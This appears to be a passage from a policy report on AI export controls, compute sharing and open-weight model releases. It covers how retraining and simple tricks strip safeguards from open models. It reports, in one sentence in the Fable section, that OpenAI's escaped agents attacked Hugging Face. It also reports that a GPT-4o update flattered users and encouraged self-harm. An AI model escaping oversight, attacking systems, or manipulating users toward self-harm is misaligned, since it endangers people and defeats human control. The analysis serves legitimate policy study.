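The amounts documented in court cases are smaller but more certain. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the chips involved, the H200, to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule followed in January 2026. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings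 Attached* describes its conditions, which include tests by an independent American laboratory and lists of remote users in China and seven other places.

The November rule is too recent for anyone to know how much it will slow Chinese developers. They may keep some access to overseas computing through licences or small rentals. If they lose most of it, their new models will probably take longer to develop, and people in other countries who use Chinese open-weight models will have to wait too.

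It is hard to say how much of China's shortage the controls have caused. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and would probably have had a large lead anyway. But Epoch AI's figures fit the idea that the controls have pushed Chinese companies towards weaker chips.

### The security case

Supporters of the controls argue that whoever has the computing power can build the most dangerous systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that China and other embargoed countries could use advanced AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction", coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. A data centre in Malaysia can train an advanced model as well as one in Shanghai, so if the controls covered only shipments to China, Chinese companies could still train such models by renting chips abroad. Chips are also easier to control than software, which a company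 can copy in seconds.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that democracies should build as much AI computing capacity as possible within their own borders, and uses a financial model of data centres to show governments how to attract it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes AI as a strategic contest with China and expects the United States to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026).

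If these supporters are right about the danger, delaying China by a few years could justify large sacrifices. The US government's conduct makes their case harder to judge. It has sold access to the H200 for a share of the revenue. It also suspended an export rule on the subsidiaries of restricted companies for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Supporters can reply that the H200 is older than the Blackwell chips and that American factories need rare earths. But a government that trades away some controls will find it harder to persuade other countries that the rest are purely about security.

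### The cost to countries on neither side

The five countries that the November rule singles out have more than 600 million people. Their companies now need American approval to buy advanced chips, while American companies in the same cities do not. If a licence takes six months, a Malaysian cloud company could lose a customer to Microsoft because of the delay. Exempting American companies makes sense for security if they are easier to supervise, but it also protects incumbents, whether or not anyone intended that.

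The Commerce Department is also pressuring governments, saying it may punish countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Singapore was reviewing the rule in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that Beijing had threatened to respond. A country that trades heavily with both the United States and China could suffer whichever one it obeys.

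Some very poor countries, including Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are in the embargoed group because of wars and unrest that have nothing to do with AI. Few companies there could afford 760 H100s, so the practical harm is small for now.

### Trading chips for safety rules

Several researchers propose using the controls to strike a bargain in which countries get access to AI in return for accepting shared safety rules. Under *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, countries would redistribute some of the economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. The framework also covers what recipient countries need to have in place first. The Oxford group published a further paper, *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*,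 in September 2026. The G20 is a natural place to negotiate such a bargain because its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union.

The usual precedent is "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, with safeguards against military use. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a similar deal on AI could persuade countries to join safety agreements they would otherwise ignore. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also discusses making access conditional on joining a governance regime, but suggests that access alone would probably do little for countries without the education and infrastructure to use it.

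The terms might look like this for a supplier such as the United States and a recipient without leading AI companies.

| | Supplier | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives | Chips, rented computing or access to models | Inspections, limits on use and its own export checks |
| What it gains | Fewer places where someone could train a dangerous model in secret | AI services it could not otherwise afford |
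| How the other side would notice cheating | Deliveries or services stop | Usage records, chip counts and inspections |
| What the other side could do about it | Protest or find another supplier | Cut off access |

Under the bargain in the first row, Malawi can promise not to train a frontier model, but the promise is worth little to the United States because Malawi couldn't train one anyway. China could make a much more valuable promise, but the United States is least willing to send chips there. Countries in between, such as Malaysia and Singapore, are probably best placed for a deal because they host data centres and could stop smugglers. The 2025 rule would have rewarded them for helping, while the November rule relies mostly on threats if they don't.

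Recipients would find it fairly hard to cheat on a large scale. Trager, Avin and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power suits regulation because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from answering users' questions rises and falls with the time of day. A cloud company could spot the difference without reading its customers' data, though a customer who split the work between several suppliers would be harder to catch.

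The risks of sharing also depend on what is shared. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a proposal for American policy, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power but admits that the line between them is fuzzy. Computing power can be both, since 1,000 chips could be used to read X-rays or to help a hacker. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing technology could narrow a leader's advantage and tempt a follower to rejoin a race it had given up. Sharing cash or finished medical services carries much less of that risk.

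### When access becomes pressure

A supplier that can cut off a country for cheating can also cut it off for any other reason. Suppose a government runs its hospitals and tax office on rented computing, and losing it suddenly would cost $200 million. The supplier's government could then demand any concession that would cost the country less than $200 million, such as dropping a digital services tax, and the country would be better off giving in. If the country had a year's notice and could switch suppliers in that time for $20 million, it would be better off refusing any demand that cost more than $20 million.

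Dennis and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a leading state restricts a technology that markets would have spread anyway, then offers to relax the restriction as a favour. American chip policy since 2025 comes close to this for the middle group of countries, although the United States had security reasons for the restrictions. No government appears to have shut down another country's rented AI to win a concession, but the threats of tariffs over digital taxes suggest that some would be willing to do so.

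Recipients have proposed several protections. A 2024 paper for T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, proposed barring mechanisms for controlling chips remotely unless countries agreed to them by consensus. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of durable access to computing, data and models. But each protection would weaken the supplier's main way to enforce the safety rules. As a compromise, an independent panel could decide when a breach justifies cutting off a recipient, but the United States would have to give up its power to decide alone.

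Competition between suppliers would protect recipients without any such agreement. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, fear that countries will instead have to depend on either the United States or China. They see India as a possible exception, because foreign AI companies badly want access to its huge market.

### What the summits produced

India tested that influence when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits, but its commitments were voluntary. At one session, speakers discussed India's 38,000 publicly supported AI chips and a platform for sharing computing, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. India is paying for those chips, though, and they mainly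 serve Indian users. At another session, described in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson argued that universal agreement was out of reach and that countries with few resources might pool their computing instead.

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. That leaves little room for a deal in which Washington accepts outside rules on when it may withdraw access. In September, G20 members including China approved American-backed guidelines that warn against strict regulation, according to Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light-Touch AI Rules* (2026).

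The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a wider membership but less power. The General Assembly created it in 2025 as a yearly meeting, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. It includes the 118 countries that, by a UN count, had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) urged the organisers to make it "action-orientated". But the Dialogue cannot levy taxes, allocate chips or bind governments, and it does not appear to have produced any new funding or obligations.

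At the New Delhi summit, Secretary-General António Guterres made the UN's most concrete funding proposal, a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. Even if governments and companies paid in full, the fund would cover only about 8% of the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre.

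## Open-weight models and restricted releases

The supplier of an open-weight model can't withdraw it from anyone who has downloaded it. A country can therefore keep using the model even if the supplier objects, but so can a criminal. Governments have mostly left developers to decide whether to publish a model's weights. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness.

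### What users get from a download

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists the main advantages of open-weight models. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to their needs, and the developer can't change or retire the version they rely on.

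These advantages matter most to people companies have little commercial reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

Open models are usually cheaper too. In AISI's tests, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model that did less well.

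Running a large model is expensive, even if the download is free. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Running it would take about eight H100 chips. Renting those at $2.50 an hour each costs $14,400 a month, the same as 720 subscriptions at $20. A clinic with ten staff would spend less on subscriptions, but a health ministry with several thousand might save money by running its own model, if eight chips could keep up with the demand.

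In Mozilla's survey of software developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The developers' most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Downloading a model also protects users only for that model. Its developer can stop publishing the weights of new models at any time, and users who need the latest abilities will then have to pay someone for access. The developers they depend on are mostly Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them.

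### Three months behind, or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The French company Mistral had published the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in late October. Large 4 was presumably at least as far behind as Kimi, since Kimi led all open models on this index.

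Estimates for hacking ability show a longer lag between open-weight and closed models. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on short security tasks and on simulated attacks against a company network. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from Epoch AI to assess the later GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
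| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability, average for the best open models | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up on hacking. The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

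Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

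### What a developer gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to show how much control a developer gives up when it publishes weights.

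Some safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous requests, and users can leave these out. Others are part of the model, but further training can undo them. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

### Deep Ignorance

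Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, which is one reason these safeguards are easy to undo. Even the best methods for removing this knowledge afterwards withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

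O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, a program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats, and about 8% of documents contained at least two. The strictest version excluded all of these. Another version also used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

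For safety, the researchers tested the models on relatively harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge matched the unfiltered model's. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text, as an ordinary company might do, did not restore the knowledge either.

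O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool, and that no defence they tried stopped an attacker who combined methods. They also say that filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general behaviour such as abusive language. Their models were small and weaker than others of their size, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether someone could build a weapon.

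They also say that 10,000 steps is not very much, because an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably pay for more. They think the harder part may be finding good training material. The test questions and related documents they used had cost over $200,000 to produce.

### Safeguards since 2025

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable data could undo the Deep Ignorance safeguard with less than $100 of computing. So the protection depends almost entirely on attackers lacking data and skill.

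Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also tested filtering on models that biologists use to study proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. But retraining restored most of the lost ability, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model. The effect of filtering and the cost of reversing it both grew with model size, which gives some hope that filtering would work better on larger models.

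Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and regularly pushed their models away from the unwanted subject during training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. In their smallest model, relearning medicine took three times as much text as it did after filtering alone. In the largest, with about a billion parameters, it took 20 times as much. But relearning takes so little text after filtering alone that an attacker would still need only about two million tokens, roughly the length of 15 books.

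It is still unclear how well filtering would work for hacking. A model that can't recognise a flaw in a program can't repair it either, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political objection, warning that the same methods let a developer or government remove whatever information it dislikes. A country that relied on such a model might never learn what had been removed.

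### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, in a statement on November 24. Attackers had combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the hacking tools.

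According to the NCSC, attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but AI had not given them new methods. Their tools were also noisy enough to detect easily. The agency wrote that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice.

This evidence only partly supports the case against open weights. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, so we can't tell how many attacks would have failed without published weights. Keeping weights secret doesn't keep criminals out, because they can get access through resellers. But a company can close a reseller's account once it discovers the reselling, while it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

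The NCSC's reassurance is about measures organisations could take, but many don't take them. A small hospital may have no security staff and run old equipment it can't afford to replace. In December the agency sounded more worried, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

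### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had tried the opposite approach in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

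Anthropic named 11 outside partners at the launch, all based in the United States.

| Type of organisation | Named partners |
|---|---|
| Cloud services, software and devices | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft |
| Chips and network equipment | Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia |
| Computer security | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks |
| Banking | JPMorgan Chase |
| Open-source software | Linux Foundation |

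More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but the announcement did not name them. AISI tested the model for the British government. Most of the world's banks, hospitals, utilities and governments had no access. Most security companies also had no access and had to compete with two that did. Amazon and Google had already invested in Anthropic.

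It made sense to start with these partners because billions of people use the software they maintain. If the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a clinic in Malawi can install the repair for free. The programme therefore spread some of its benefits very widely, even though very few organisations had access to the model. The approach does much less for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, unless someone with access to the model checks it.

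*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that users of the restricted model had found more than 10,000 flaws by September. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious or how many an older model would have missed.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This supports Anthropic's decision not to release the model to everyone. It gives less support to the idea that defenders needed Mythos in particular, since they have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

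### How much time the restriction bought

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. The same tricks never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but CAISI's separate assessment makes the warning more credible. Still, GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview. If Barry's six-to-seven-month lag is measured back from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that case, the restriction provided somewhat more than four months before an open model caught up.

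Some of that time is spent getting fixes to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed in controlled experiments that GLM-5.3 could learn from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it. People with old phones that no longer get updates may never be safe from a flaw, however early a Glasswing partner found it.

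The pace of repairs has risen. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone, according to a speech quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. This is consistent with defenders having had a head start, but it could also mean that attackers were slower to adopt the technology.

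### Fable for the public, Mythos for approved users

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, alongside the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Two weeks later, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release the two models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic was therefore not entirely free to decide how to release them.

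The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and are the same underlying model. Anyone can pay for Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations that work in computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Fable's release is much wider than Project Glasswing. A translator or accountant loses almost nothing by using Fable. People who have a good reason to ask risky questions but lack approval do lose out, such as a hospital technician who wants to test the hospital's own network. Anthropic decides who qualifies, and a rejected applicant has no obvious way to appeal. A public body could make these decisions instead, or at least hear appeals, but it might favour its own country's organisations.

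Supporters of open weights argue that defenders shouldn't need anyone's permission to use a model. When OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replied that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

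Both are right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has excellent engineers and could use an open model during an attack. Most hospitals could not, and would be safer if their software suppliers had found the flaws first.

### Deciding for a particular model

The case for publishing a model's weights depends heavily on what people can already download. Amazon's release of Ergo in December probably added little danger, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on general ability and had been available for four weeks. Anthropic had a stronger case for restricting Mythos Preview in April, when no open model could do what it did. By the autumn, the case for restricting a model of that level was weaker because people could download GLM-5.3.

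| Evidence about the model | Favours publishing the weights | Favours restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that anyone can already download | About as dangerous | Much less dangerous |
| Time until someone else publishes a similar model | A few weeks | Many months |
| Defenders' ability to repair the weakness | Fast, with most users updating | Slow, or no repair possible |
| Cost of undoing the safeguards, in outside tests | High, even for a skilled attacker with data | Low |
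| People who would go without | Many, with no affordable substitute | Few, because a public version meets most needs |

Suppose that waiting four months to publish a model would cost its users $300 million in lost benefits, but publishing it now would make possible a $20 billion attack that repairs made in those four months would prevent. Waiting is better only if the chance of that attack is above 1.5%. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but outside testers can narrow the range by measuring what the model adds to the tools attackers already have.

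The answer also depends on the kind of danger. Extra time helps against hacking because engineers can use it to repair software. Four months would help much less against a model that helped people make biological weapons, since human bodies can't be repaired in the same way and a new vaccine may take longer than that to reach most people. The developer of such a model would need strong evidence that its safeguards last before publishing the weights at all, and research so far doesn't provide that evidence.

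If the concern is hacking, a developer could promise to restrict a model for a fixed period and then publish its weights. It could make the promise more believable by giving a copy of the weights to an independent body, with instructions to publish them on a set date unless new tests showed a serious danger.
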